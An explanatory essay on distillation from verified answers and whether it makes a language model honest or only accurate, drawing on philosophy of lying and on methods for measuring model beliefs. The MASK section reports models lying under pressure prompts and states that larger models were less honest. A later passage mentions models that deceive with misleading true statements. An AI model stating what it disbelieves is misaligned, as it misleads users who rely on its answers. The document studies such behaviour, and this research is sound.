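# Whether distilling externally verified answers makes a model more honest or only more accurate

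## Training a cheap model on answers that a costly check has verified

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes the probability that each token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary comes next. To produce an answer, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers first train the network on a very large body of text. They then usually train it on a smaller set of questions with written-out answers, changing its weights to make these answers more probable. This later step is called supervised fine-tuning.

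When the supplied answers come from another system, training on them is a form of distillation. *Teaching What to Look For* (2026) describes a common recipe for language models: collect responses from a teacher, then fine-tune a student on them. The teacher is often a larger model, but it can also be a procedure, such as a model with a search engine, a fact-checking program or an expert who reviews drafts. Such a procedure can establish that an answer is true, but running it on every user's question would be expensive. With distillation, the developer pays for the check once, during training, and a cheap student then answers users without it.

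The difference in computation can be large. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested a reasoning model on 100 hard multiple-choice questions. A single copy got 85.0% right using 1,473 tokens per question, while a debate among several copies got 90.0% right using 21,472. Retrieval, in which a program looks up documents and adds them to the model's input, requires storage and extra computation for the longer input, and querying the index adds delay (*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, 2025).

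Access to search also improves accuracy considerably. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), it raised models' accuracy at checking claims by 27.0 to 42.1 percentage points, excluding cases where a model declined to answer. A second search can add more. The system in *CounterRefine* (2026) drafts an answer from web results, then searches again for evidence that bears on the draft. On 4,326 short factual questions, the second search raised the share of correct answers by 4.0 points with one model and 5.8 with another, compared with a single round of retrieval.

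### From a question to a training example

In an invented case, a conductor died in March, after the student's training data ended, and a developer wants the student to answer questions about her correctly. The developer gives the teacher her name and asks whether she is still alive. The teacher runs a web search, adds the results to its input and samples several answers.

Some of these answers may be wrong even though the right page was available. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, open models' answers to sports questions were out of date in 53 of 262 cases when they relied only on search-result snippets, compared with 1 of 48 when the model cited a page it had opened. The answers are therefore checked. A person can check a short answer against a source such as an obituary. For longer answers, *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses a program that splits the response into claims, retrieves evidence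 for them and tests whether the evidence supports each one.

The check accepts "No, she died in March." The developer stores the question and this answer as a pair, does the same for many thousands of other questions, and fine-tunes the student on the pairs. After that, the student answers users' questions by itself in one pass, with no search or check.

In *Closing the Data Loop* (2026), a teacher model generates five step-by-step solutions to each problem. A second model, the verifier, receives the problem, one solution and a reference answer, and outputs 1 if the solution agrees with the reference and 0 otherwise. Only solutions marked 1 enter the training set, which ended up with 459,600 pairs. The reference answers were already available in this case, but for an open factual question, a search or an expert has to supply the answer, and that is usually the expensive part.

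### The loss

Fine-tuning on the stored pairs minimises a quantity called the loss. For one question and its verified answer, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the question, *y\** is the verified answer, and θ stands for the student's weights. π<sub>θ</sub>(*y\** | *x*) is the probability that the student assigns to the whole answer. The answer has *T* tokens; *y\**<sub>t</sub> is the token at position *t*, and *y\**<sub><t</sub> is everything before it. The two forms are equal because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum.

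The loss is about 4.6 if the student gives the verified answer a probability of 1%, about 0.7 at 50%, and about 0.01 at 99%. Training computes a small change to the weights that would lower the loss, makes it, and repeats this over all the pairs. The formula has no term for what the student itself treats as true.

### Hard targets, soft targets and on-policy distillation

The loss above uses a hard target, meaning one fixed text. At each position, one token counts as correct and every other token as wrong. *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (Nguyen, He and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The student did well in ...". If the training text continues with "physics", a hard target gives "physics" a probability of 1 and gives "maths" and "arts" zero, although both would also be reasonable.

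A soft target keeps the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives token *v* the probability *q*(*v*) and the student gives it *p*(*v*), the loss at that position is −Σ<sub>v</sub> *q*(*v*) log *p*(*v*), which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Nguyen and colleagues expected soft targets to make students less overconfident and so less prone to hallucination, which they defined as content that the input document does not support. The gains in their tests on news summaries were modest. For one student, Llama-2-7B, a score for consistency with the article rose from 73.8 to 76.2 on one dataset, while a second measure of unsupported content got slightly worse. They did not test recall of facts from memory, which a student trained on verified answers needs.

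Soft targets also require a teacher whose token probabilities the developer can read. A human reviewer supplies a text and nothing else.

With both kinds of target, the student can train on text that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation the student writes the text. It samples a response to the question, and the teacher then computes, at each position of that response, which token it would have considered likely next. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRD*, write the usual loss as

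$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t)\right], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where *p*<sub>t</sub> and *q*<sub>t</sub> are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the next token, and 𝔼 is the average over questions and sampled responses. The quantity *D*<sub>KL</sub> is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they diverge. The benefit is that the teacher's corrections fall on the mistakes the student actually makes. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compares the two approaches with the same teachers and prompts, so that the only difference is which model generated the training text. According to *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026), the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5, three recent model families, have used on-policy distillation in their training.

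With hard targets, the check filters which answers enter the training set. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) points out that the on-policy loss measures only the distance between the student and the teacher, not whether the teacher is correct. The paper proposes running the verifier on sample answers from the teacher for each prompt before relying on the teacher's scores. Another option is to include the verified answer in the teacher's input, so that the teacher can use it when scoring the student's attempts.

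### Three systems and what they gained

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) took this second route in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. They generated questions and answers from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which were too recent to be in the training data of their model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One question was which regions the 2025 Myanmar earthquake affected. The same model served as both teacher and student, but the teacher received the article and the answer along with the question, while the student received only the question.

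The results were scored on the share of answers with every detail correct, the share with correct information and no false statements, and accuracy on indirect questions, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025.

| Method | Every detail correct (%) | Correct, nothing false (%) | Indirect questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Further training on the articles' text | 9 | 37 | 7 |
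| Supervised fine-tuning on the answers | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| On-policy distillation | 89 | 100 | 98 |
| Retrieval that always finds the right article | 91 | 100 | 100 |

The distilled student came within two points of perfect retrieval on the strictest score, without using retrieval. Training it took about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude from the last column that fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce particular answers without reliably building the facts into its wider knowledge. That may be right, but the fine-tuned student's 80% on indirect questions is no lower than its strict score on direct ones, so these figures are weak evidence that it could state facts it couldn't use.

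The corpus was also small, about 200,000 tokens. The results look less clear-cut at larger scale, where *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* still finds a substantial gap between models that answer from memory and models that have the source text in their input.

Han, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Lookups to Lessons*, distilled retrieval over all of English Wikipedia. Their teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model with retrieved passages in its input, and they stored its 64 most probable tokens at each position as soft targets. The student was the same model without the passages, plus a trained add-on network that adjusts its output. Averaged over five question-answering datasets, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 25.91% to 26.74%. Across 38,627 questions, the add-on changed 704 answers from wrong to right and 381 from right to wrong, so it affected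 more answers than the average suggests.

This pipeline doesn't check the teacher's answers individually, and retrieval is a poor substitute for such a check. When Han and colleagues gave the original model retrieved passages as it answered, its exact-match score on three of the five datasets fell by an average of 5.42 points.

The check can also be a debate among copies of a model. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) had three copies of a small model answer a question, exchange their reasoning and answer again. The majority answer counted as accepted. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate the accepted responses, with the loss given above, raised its accuracy when answering alone from 29.67% to 30.84% on one set of mathematics problems but lowered it from 57.93% to 42.09% on another. Training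 that contrasted accepted responses with rejected ones raised its accuracy to 51.18% and 77.36%, which suggests that the rejected responses contain information that imitation doesn't use. However, this check relies on agreement among copies of one model, which can all make the same mistake.

### What reaches the student

With hard targets, the student receives the text of the answer. With soft targets or on-policy distillation, it also receives the teacher's token probabilities. It does not receive the sources, the check, or the reason the answer passed. In *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026), which uses the method to repair structured workflows, the verifier provides only a yes or no for each answer, and the rest of the training is ordinary fine-tuning. The student does not receive the teacher's internal workings either. Yang and colleagues note that losses of this kind compare only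 next-token probabilities, and that two networks can agree closely on those while their internal states differ widely.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that their student model sometimes opened its answers with "Based on the text..." even though it had no text. It had picked up the phrase from its teacher, which had an article in its input and sometimes opened its answers that way. They mostly removed the phrase by leaving the first few tokens out of the loss, though they call this a heuristic fix.

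A student model trained only on accepted answers is also not trained to distinguish good answers from bad ones, since every pair in its training set passed the check. When a user asks about something outside that set, the model still answers in the style of the verified answers and has no way to determine whether its answer would have passed the check.

Before fine-tuning, the student answers that the conductor is alive. This is false, but it fits everything else the student does with her name. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines an honest system as one that believes what it states, so by that definition the answer is honest. After fine-tuning, the student correctly answers that she died in March. Suppose, though, that it still lists her when asked to propose guest conductors for next season, and treats her as living in every other relevant task. The student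 then gives a correct answer that it represents as false. Has the training made the student more honest, or has it made the student more accurate by teaching it to assert something it does not believe?

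## Accuracy, truthfulness and honesty

For any question, let T be the true answer, B the answer the speaker believes, and S the answer the speaker states. These three can differ. For the question about the conductor, T is that the conductor died in March. The fine-tuned student's S is the same, but its B is unknown.

Accuracy is the share of stated answers that match the truth (S = T). Honesty compares the stated answer with the speaker's belief, B. An honest speaker states an answer only when S = B, so it gives no answer where it has no belief. Truthfulness also compares S with T, but it describes how a speaker behaves rather than a score on a set of questions. A truthful speaker avoids false statements, and it can do that by declining to answer. For example, a speaker that answers 100 questions and gets 85 right would have stated nothing false if it had declined the other 15, although it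 would have known no more.

These definitions limit how far accuracy can outrun belief. Take only the questions that a speaker answers. Let *a* be its accuracy, *b* its belief accuracy (the share with B = T), and *g* the belief-statement gap, meaning the share on which S differs from B or the speaker has no B at all. If P stands for a share of these questions, and a missing belief counts both as B ≠ T and as S ≠ B, then

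$$a - b = P(S = T,\, B \neq T) - P(S \neq T,\, B = T) \;\le\; P(S \neq B) = g$$

The inequality holds because S and B must differ whenever S is true and B is not. If training raises a student's accuracy from 60% to 90% while its belief accuracy stays at 60%, at least 30% of its answers will not match its beliefs. A fully honest speaker, with *g* equal to zero, is exactly as accurate as its beliefs. If a student's beliefs were more accurate than its answers before training, its accuracy can rise while the gap shrinks.

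### How researchers draw the line

Evans and colleagues write their definitions as conditionals that hold for every sentence S:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{Truthful:}\quad & \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S) \\ \text{Undeluded:}\quad & \text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S) \\ \text{Honest:}\quad & \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S) \end{aligned}$$

A system that is both honest and undeluded is also truthful, because it believes everything it states and everything it believes is true. A truthful system is not necessarily honest, since it could state only truths and believe none of them. Evans and colleagues nevertheless expect a fully truthful system to be "almost guaranteed to be honest", presumably because a system could hardly get everything right without knowing the answers. That is plausible for a system that works out for itself what is true, but less so for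 a distilled student, which only has to reproduce truths the teacher has already found.

They recommend holding AI systems to a standard of truthfulness, partly because nobody then has to determine what a system believes. They also see a loophole in a standard of honesty, which they call strategic delusion. A system that gains from stating a falsehood can comply by coming to believe it. The same mechanism would be welcome with verified targets, because if training rewards a true statement and the student's belief shifts to match it, the statement, the belief and the truth all agree.

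Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, adopt the same distinction and sort failures of truthfulness by cause. In a capability failure, the model states what it believes, but the belief is wrong. In a case of dishonesty, the model does not state what it believes. Zou and colleagues object that most evaluations cannot separate the two because they check only whether the output is correct. Such evaluations also give full marks to a true statement that the model disbelieves, which this classification leaves out because it is not a failure of truthfulness. The later MASK benchmark scores honesty and accuracy separately.

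In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) define an honest model as one that answers a question when it knows the answer and otherwise admits that it doesn't. They train models to do this, which requires determining what a model knows. That is hard because developers rarely disclose their training data, and a model that has learned a fact may fail to produce it when someone rephrases the question. Yang and colleagues therefore count a model as knowing an answer if it can answer the question correctly.

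This substitution rests on two assumptions. The first is that when a common model gets a general-knowledge question wrong, it is more likely to have made something up than to have learned a false belief. The second is that a model which knows the right answer will generally not give a wrong one, unless someone has prompted or fine-tuned it to do so or put it in an unusual situation.

Both assumptions are reasonable for ordinary trivia questions, and Yang and colleagues say that the approximation is far from perfect. But the assumptions rule out the cases that matter most for distillation, in which a model disbelieves a correct answer or knows an answer and doesn't say it. If a researcher applied the same test to a student model trained on verified answers, every correct answer would count as known, and therefore as honest, whatever else the student treated as true.

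### The combinations of T, B and S

Suppose that a traveller asks a station porter which platform the York train leaves from, and that it leaves from platform 4.

| Porter's belief (B) | Porter's answer (S) | How this comes about | Accurate (S = T) | Honest (S = B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | He has just read the departure board | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 7 | He dislikes the traveller and wants her to miss the train | No | No |
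| 7 | 7 | He read the board before the platform changed | No | Yes |
| 7 | 4 | He tries to mislead her and picks the right platform by accident | Yes | No |
| 7 | 2 | He tries to mislead her and picks another wrong platform | No | No |
| None | 4 | It is his first day, and he guesses so as to seem helpful | Yes | No |
| None | 7 | He guesses in the same way and is unlucky | No | No |

The new porter can honestly reply "I don't know", but the same reply would be dishonest from a porter who has just read the board. Saying nothing violates none of the definitions, because they apply only to statements.

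The answer "platform 7" appears three times in the table, as a lie, a sincere error and a guess. Someone who checks only the platform cannot tell them apart. Yang and colleagues make a related distinction for language models. They call a false output a faithful hallucination when it matches what the model has learned, and an unfaithful one when the model makes it up, including when it has learned nothing relevant. On their account, a developer can fix a faithful hallucination only by giving the model outside information or changing what it has learned, because the output already reflects what the model has learned.

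Philosophers disagree about whether the guessing porter lies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the traditional definition requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false. The porter doesn't believe that platform 4 is wrong, so the guess isn't a lie under this definition. Thomas Carson objects that it is enough for the speaker not to believe the statement. Seana Shiffrin likewise counts an unqualified assertion as a lie if the speaker is agnostic about it.

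David Simpson's account of assertion, also in the encyclopedia, is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it and invite the listener's trust on that basis. On this account, the new porter's guess is a problem whether or not it is a lie, because he presents himself as having a belief that he lacks. He could have avoided this by saying "I'm guessing, but try platform 4."

### A true statement that its speaker disbelieves

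A porter who believes the answer is 7 but says 4 helps the traveller only by luck, and nobody would rely on him again. A speaker who disbelieves what she says but is reliably right is a harder case.

Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, uses cases of this kind to argue against the view that people should assert only what they know. In one, Stella is a fourth-grade teacher and a devout Christian who believes in creationism. She admits that this belief rests on faith and not on evidence, and she thinks teachers have a duty to present what the evidence best supports. She therefore tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, although she neither believes nor knows this. Lackey calls this a selfless assertion and argues that Stella does not deserve criticism for it. She proposes that people should assert only what it is reasonable for them to believe. Stella meets that norm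 because her evidence makes it reasonable for her to believe in evolution, even though she doesn't.

Stella's statement, like the lucky porter's, is true but doesn't match what she believes. Her pupils can depend on her, though, since she chose the statement because the evidence supports it.

One objection to the example is that Stella may believe what she teaches. In four experiments, readers of stories about selfless assertion took the speakers to believe and know what they asserted. Some philosophers distinguish believing a claim from accepting it, which means adopting it for a purpose such as teaching without being convinced of it. If Stella believes in evolution in the ordinary sense, then S = B and she is honest, but if she only accepts it, then S ≠ B still holds. Whether S = B therefore depends on what counts as her belief, and her lessons may be poor evidence of that because she follows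 the syllabus when she teaches.

### Whether a lie has to be false

Even if Stella's statement isn't honest, whether she is lying to her class depends on the definition of lying. Under the traditional definition, to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. Stella meets this definition if she wants her pupils to believe what she tells them. Lackey's own definition, which the encyclopedia also gives, requires an intention to be deceptive, for example by concealing evidence. Stella conceals no evidence about evolution, so she probably doesn't lie in Lackey's sense.

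Other philosophers add the condition that the statement must be false. Their opponents cite Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which fascist guards question Pablo Ibbieta about where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks that Gris is at his cousins' house and, to mislead the guards, says that he is in the cemetery. Gris is in fact there, and the guards arrest him. Ibbieta lied under the traditional definition, but under the stricter one he only tried to lie.

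In *The Truth about Lying*, Turri and Turri (2015) tested whether ordinary speakers think someone has lied when he says something he believes is false but is actually true. In their story, federal agents ask Jacob where his friend Mary is. Jacob thinks she is at her brother's house, so to mislead them he says she is at the grocery store, which is where she actually is. In the first experiment, 170 US residents answered yes or no to whether Jacob had lied or, in another version, whether he had told the truth. 78.3% said that he lied or denied that he told the truth. Only 8% gave those answers when Jacob tried to help the agents but was mistaken.

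Turri and Turri suspected that this format left people no way to condemn Jacob's intention except by calling him a liar. Participants might also have been answering from Jacob's point of view. In a second experiment, 167 new participants chose among four descriptions of what Jacob tried to do and whether he succeeded. Of those who read that he said something true but believed it was false, 88% chose "He tried to tell a lie but failed to tell a lie", and 5% (2 of 41) chose the option that he tried to lie and succeeded. A failed lie might still be a lie, so in a third experiment they asked 80 people whether Jacob tried to lie and did, or tried to lie but only thinks he did. When his statement was true, 10% said that he lied, compared with 90% when it was false. Turri and Turri concluded that a statement must be false to be a lie.

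Wiegmann and colleagues (2016) replied that the new answer options were unnatural for anyone who thinks that disbelief is enough for a lie. On that view, someone who intentionally says what he disbelieves cannot fail to lie. Participants who held it might have thought the question was whether Jacob managed to say something false. Wiegmann and colleagues repeated both experiments and added the missing fact to each option, so that participants chose between saying that Jacob lied "although what he said turned out to be true" and saying that he did not lie "because" it turned out to be true. The share who said that he lied was 72% with the second experiment's options and 81% with the third's.

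Turri and Turri returned to the question in 2021 with a scenario in which Karen tells a neighbour that her children did not swim in his pool while he was away. She thinks they did, but they didn't. Given two options, 74% of participants chose "Karen thinks she lied but did not actually lie". The earlier objection applies again. For someone who holds that disbelief is enough for a lie, Karen cannot be wrong about whether she lied, so the option makes no sense if read literally. In the same paper, participants who learned that a speaker was lying strongly inferred that the statement was false. Turri and Turri suggest that lying may be a prototype concept, in which falsity is central to a typical lie. This is a weaker claim than that lying requires falsity, which Chernak, Dietrich and colleagues (2021) say the evidence supports.

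What counts as a lie may also vary with language and age. In a dissertation based on questionnaires in four countries, Adha found that Indonesian and Chinese respondents gave most weight to whether a statement was false, while Hungarians and Russians gave most weight to whether the speaker disbelieved it. In *If someone is wrong but sincere, is it a lie?*, a study of 194 children, Cantarero, Król and colleagues (2025) found that 5- and 6-year-olds were more likely than 9- and 10-year-olds to call objectively false statements lies.

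The case that lying requires falsity looks weaker, at least for English-speaking adults. Most of them call Jacob a liar when asked plainly, and most still do when the answer options remind them that his statement was true. But a change of wording moved the share from 5% to 72%, so none of these figures is strong evidence on its own.

The dispute also has limited bearing on honesty, because both sides accept that Jacob spoke against his belief and disagree about whether the word "lie" applies. Turri and Turri consistently call his true statement dishonest, and most participants who denied that he lied agreed that he had tried to. Evans and colleagues define an AI lie as a false statement selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no effort to make it true. A student that gives a verified answer it disbelieves is therefore not lying in their sense, but it does not meet their definition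 of honesty.

### A good source that is not honest

The case for separating good sources from honest ones runs as follows:

1. A speaker is a good source on a subject if its statements on that subject are reliably true.
2. Statements can be reliably true because something other than the speaker's beliefs selects them, such as a syllabus or an external check.
3. So a speaker can be a good source on a subject without believing what it states.
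4. A speaker is honest only if it believes what it states.
5. So a speaker can be a good source without being honest.

Stella is an example if she disbelieves what she teaches. The student from the conductor case is another if it still treats the conductor as alive in its other tasks. The steps follow from one another, so a critic has to reject one of the definitions or show that the conclusion doesn't matter.

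One reply is that some speakers do not speak for themselves. A court interpreter who says "I was at home that night" is not claiming to have been at home. Stella may similarly be speaking for her school or for biology as a discipline, in which case the institution's belief matters and hers does not. Evans and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a company's spokesperson sincerely tells the public something that other staff know to be false. They suggest that the company has lied even if the spokesperson has not. If an institution can lie through a sincere speaker, it can presumably also be honest through a speaker who disbelieves what she says. A developer could say the same of a student model, since the student only delivers an answer that the developer endorses and the check supports.

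This defence works if the listener understands the arrangement and the institution has a view on the question. Everyone in a courtroom knows what an interpreter does, but a nine-year-old may not know that Stella is speaking for anyone else. If a pupil asks something that the syllabus doesn't cover, such as whether dogs and wolves share an ancestor, Stella has to fall back on her own views, and she sounds the same when she does. Users are no better able to tell when a student model is answering a question outside its training set.

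The other reply is that the conclusion is correct but doesn't matter. Travellers use a printed timetable without complaint, even though it has no beliefs. On this view, listeners need statements that are reliably true and have no reason to care whether the source believes them. This seems right for someone who wants a single fact on a question that the check covered. A patient who needs to know whether two drugs interact is better off with a verified answer than with a sincere mistake.

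### What a listener loses

Most listeners use a statement for more than the fact it contains, and several of these uses depend on S tracking B. The most obvious is learning which answers the speaker doubts. Suppose a speaker answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. If it sounds equally confident in every answer, the listener can only give each one an 80% chance of being true. If it instead expresses doubt about 25 answers, 15 of which are wrong, the other 75 contain only 5 errors. The listener can then trust those 75 at 93% and check the doubtful ones elsewhere, so the speaker is much more useful without being more accurate. If the speaker has learned to reproduce confident answers whatever it believes, the listener can't tell which ones it doubts.

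A developer could restore some of this by training the student to state how likely each answer is to be correct. A model is well calibrated when the confidence it expresses matches how often it is right. Yang and colleagues point out that researchers measure calibration against facts about the world, so a well-calibrated model is not necessarily honest. A student could learn to say "I'm 90% sure" about answers of a certain kind, be right nine times in ten, and still treat a different answer as true.

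Listeners also lose a second opinion. If the teacher mistakes a namesake's obituary for the conductor's, a person who saw her perform last week would object. An honest student with good evidence that she is alive would too, which could prompt someone to recheck the obituary. A student that repeats the verified answer gives no such warning. If several models learn from the same verified set, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the original check, though a user who consults all of them may take it for independent confirmation.

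Follow-up questions become less informative too. Evans and colleagues describe truthfulness amplification, in which a user tests a system's earlier statement by asking further questions, such as whether a trusted third party would judge it misleading. The method requires truthful answers to the follow-ups as well. A student model that has learned only the wording of a fact may answer correctly, then reason from its old belief when asked what follows from that fact. The user sees two contradictory answers and cannot easily tell which one came from external verification.

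### "X" and "the check found X"

Stella could keep her lesson and avoid the problem by telling the class that the scientific evidence supports the evolution of modern humans from *Homo erectus*. She believes the evidence supports this, and she would not be asserting outright that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*.

"X" and "the check found X" differ in when they are true and when someone can honestly say them. If a check is mistaken, "the check found X" is true even though X is false. Someone who believes that the check found X can honestly say so while doubting X or having no view on it. The attributed form also directs the listener's trust towards the check instead of the speaker. The listener then has to do some work to judge how reliable the check is, but can also ask when it took place and what it covered.

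In the conductor example, the student could answer, "A search of obituaries found that she died in March." Unlike the plain answer, this can be honest even if the student doesn't believe that she died, but the student must believe that the search took place. Imitation can produce the words without that belief too, as it did with the stray "Based on the text..." in Shenfeld and colleagues' student. A student that has learned to begin with "A search found..." may do so for a musician whom nobody looked up, which would make the attribution false.

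## What a language model believes and how it is measured

To tell whether the student in the conductor example is honest, a researcher has to find out what it believes. A person's behaviour is evidence of their beliefs. Someone who books tickets for the conductor's next concert, for example, presumably thinks she is alive. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that there is much less evidence of what a language model believes, because it only produces text. Everything in the prompt can also influence that text, so clever prompting alone cannot reveal the model's beliefs. Asking the model to report them is also unreliable, since it can give whatever reply its training favoured without drawing on any internal record.

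Some critics go further and argue that a system trained to predict the next word has no beliefs to measure. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Evolution selects for reproduction, yet it has produced humans who track the truth, at least about some things. Similarly, a network may track which statements are true because this helps it predict text, and whether it does so is an empirical question. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the related arguments that models cannot understand prompts about the external world and that memorisation and shallow shortcuts fully explain what models do.

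*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin, 2026) proposes a way to test whether it is useful to describe a language model as holding beliefs. Smolin infers a single number, read as a degree of belief, from some of a model's outputs and checks whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. He finds that the description is useful for highly capable models, and that predictability generally rises with capability. On this approach, a model believes something to the extent that the belief explains its behavior across many settings. Researchers look for such beliefs in four main ways, and the results don't always agree.

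### Consistent answers to neutral questions

The simplest way to measure a model's belief is to ask it a plain question several times, with nothing in the prompt that rewards a false answer. If the answers agree, the researcher takes them as the model's belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to measure honesty separately from accuracy. It has 1,500 examples, each about a proposition with a known truth value, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%).

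The test has four steps:

1. The model receives a pressure prompt, which gives it a reason to say something false. In an invented case, its instructions make it the press officer of a group that claims to have almost ended poverty, and a journalist asks whether the 2020 rate was above 5%. The reply supplies S, the model's statement.
2. The researchers ask the same model about the poverty rate three times without pressure. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions about related details. If the answers agree, they supply B, the model's belief. Otherwise the model counts as having no belief.
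3. A second language model acts as a judge and converts each reply into a value for the proposition. A vague reply such as "some people say so" counts as no answer.
4. A program compares S with B to measure honesty, and B with the truth, T, to measure belief accuracy.

Ren and colleagues call it a lie when S differs from B. They don't check separately whether the model intends to mislead, because they wrote the scenarios so that a false answer would plausibly mislead someone. They labelled 150 examples by hand to validate the automatic scoring, and the two sets of verdicts agreed 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, with the pressure removed, whether its earlier answers had been true. Its self-reports matched the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly either lied or been honest.

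In early 2025, the share of examples on which a model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, because many replies were evasive. Developers have since replaced these models, but the comparison across sizes is still informative. For 27 models, Ren and colleagues computed the rank correlation of training compute with belief accuracy and with honesty. A rank correlation is 100% when two rankings are identical and −100% when one reverses the other. The correlation was 87.3% for belief accuracy and −59.9% for honesty, so models trained with more compute tended to know more but be less honest under pressure.

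Part of the second result may come from the scoring. The honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, and MASK counts a statement as a lie only if it contradicts a consistent belief of the model. Larger models gave consistent answers more often, so they had more beliefs to contradict. The share of lies is also smaller than the belief-statement gap, because the gap includes confident statements with no belief behind them. MASK also leaves out statements that mislead without being false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models reliably deceive in this way.

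The main weakness of neutral questions is the assumption that the answers are sincere. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) consider a model fine-tuned to claim the sky is green. The model might have come to believe this, or it might be lying. It might also have learned the reply as a conditioned reflex, with nothing inside it that marks the claim as false. Repeating the question cannot distinguish these cases, because the model says "green" every time in all three.

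### Probabilities over candidate answers

A single answer also doesn't show how close the model came to giving a different one. Researchers can see this in the probabilities the model computes. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and recorded the probability of each letter. Their largest models were well calibrated in this format.

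For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues had the model propose an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True". It measures whether the model can recognise a correct answer, which can be easier than producing one. When they kept only the answers with a P(True) above 0.5, accuracy rose.

These probabilities depend heavily on how the researcher asks. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell significantly. P(True) was less well calibrated when the prompt contained no worked examples, and models tended to rate their own answers as more plausible. Models trained further on human feedback looked miscalibrated until the researchers adjusted the temperature, a setting that spreads the probabilities out or concentrates them. These changes don't affect the facts in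 question, so a probability of 0.8 in one format can't simply be read as a degree of belief of 0.8.

With free answers, a model also divides its probability among different wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington". Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, deal with this by looking at how a model ranks many answers to one question. They pair every correct answer with every incorrect one and compute

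$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\,\tilde a) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[s(a) > s(\tilde a)\right]$$

Here Ω is the set of pairs, *a* is a correct answer, *ã* is an incorrect one, and *s* is any score derived from the model. The bracket is 1 if the correct answer has the higher score and 0 otherwise, so *K* is the fraction of pairs that the score ranks correctly.

One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table gives the scores for six candidate answers from Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters.

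| Candidate | Correct | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

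Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. The probability of generating each answer ranks "Volvo" above three of the four wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so *K* is 3/8. P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and level with the fourth, "BMW Group", and it ranks "Volvo" above two, so *K* is 5/8. The scores in the last column, which come from the model's internal activations, rank all eight pairs correctly.

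### Probes on activations

As a model processes a sentence, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. To build a probe, a researcher runs many true and false statements through the model, records one layer's activations at the end of each statement, and fits a simple classifier that predicts from them whether the statement is true. The probe takes the activations for a new statement and outputs a number between 0 and 1. If the classifier has found how the model represents truth, this number indicates whether the model represents the new statement as true, regardless of what text it would generate.

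Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on answers to one set of questions and tested it on about 1,700 others, about people's spouses, manufacturers, record labels and book authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and added the correct answer if it had not appeared. The probe had a higher average *K* than any score based on output probabilities in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%, as it would be if the probe had a *K* of 0.70 and the best probability score had 0.50. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

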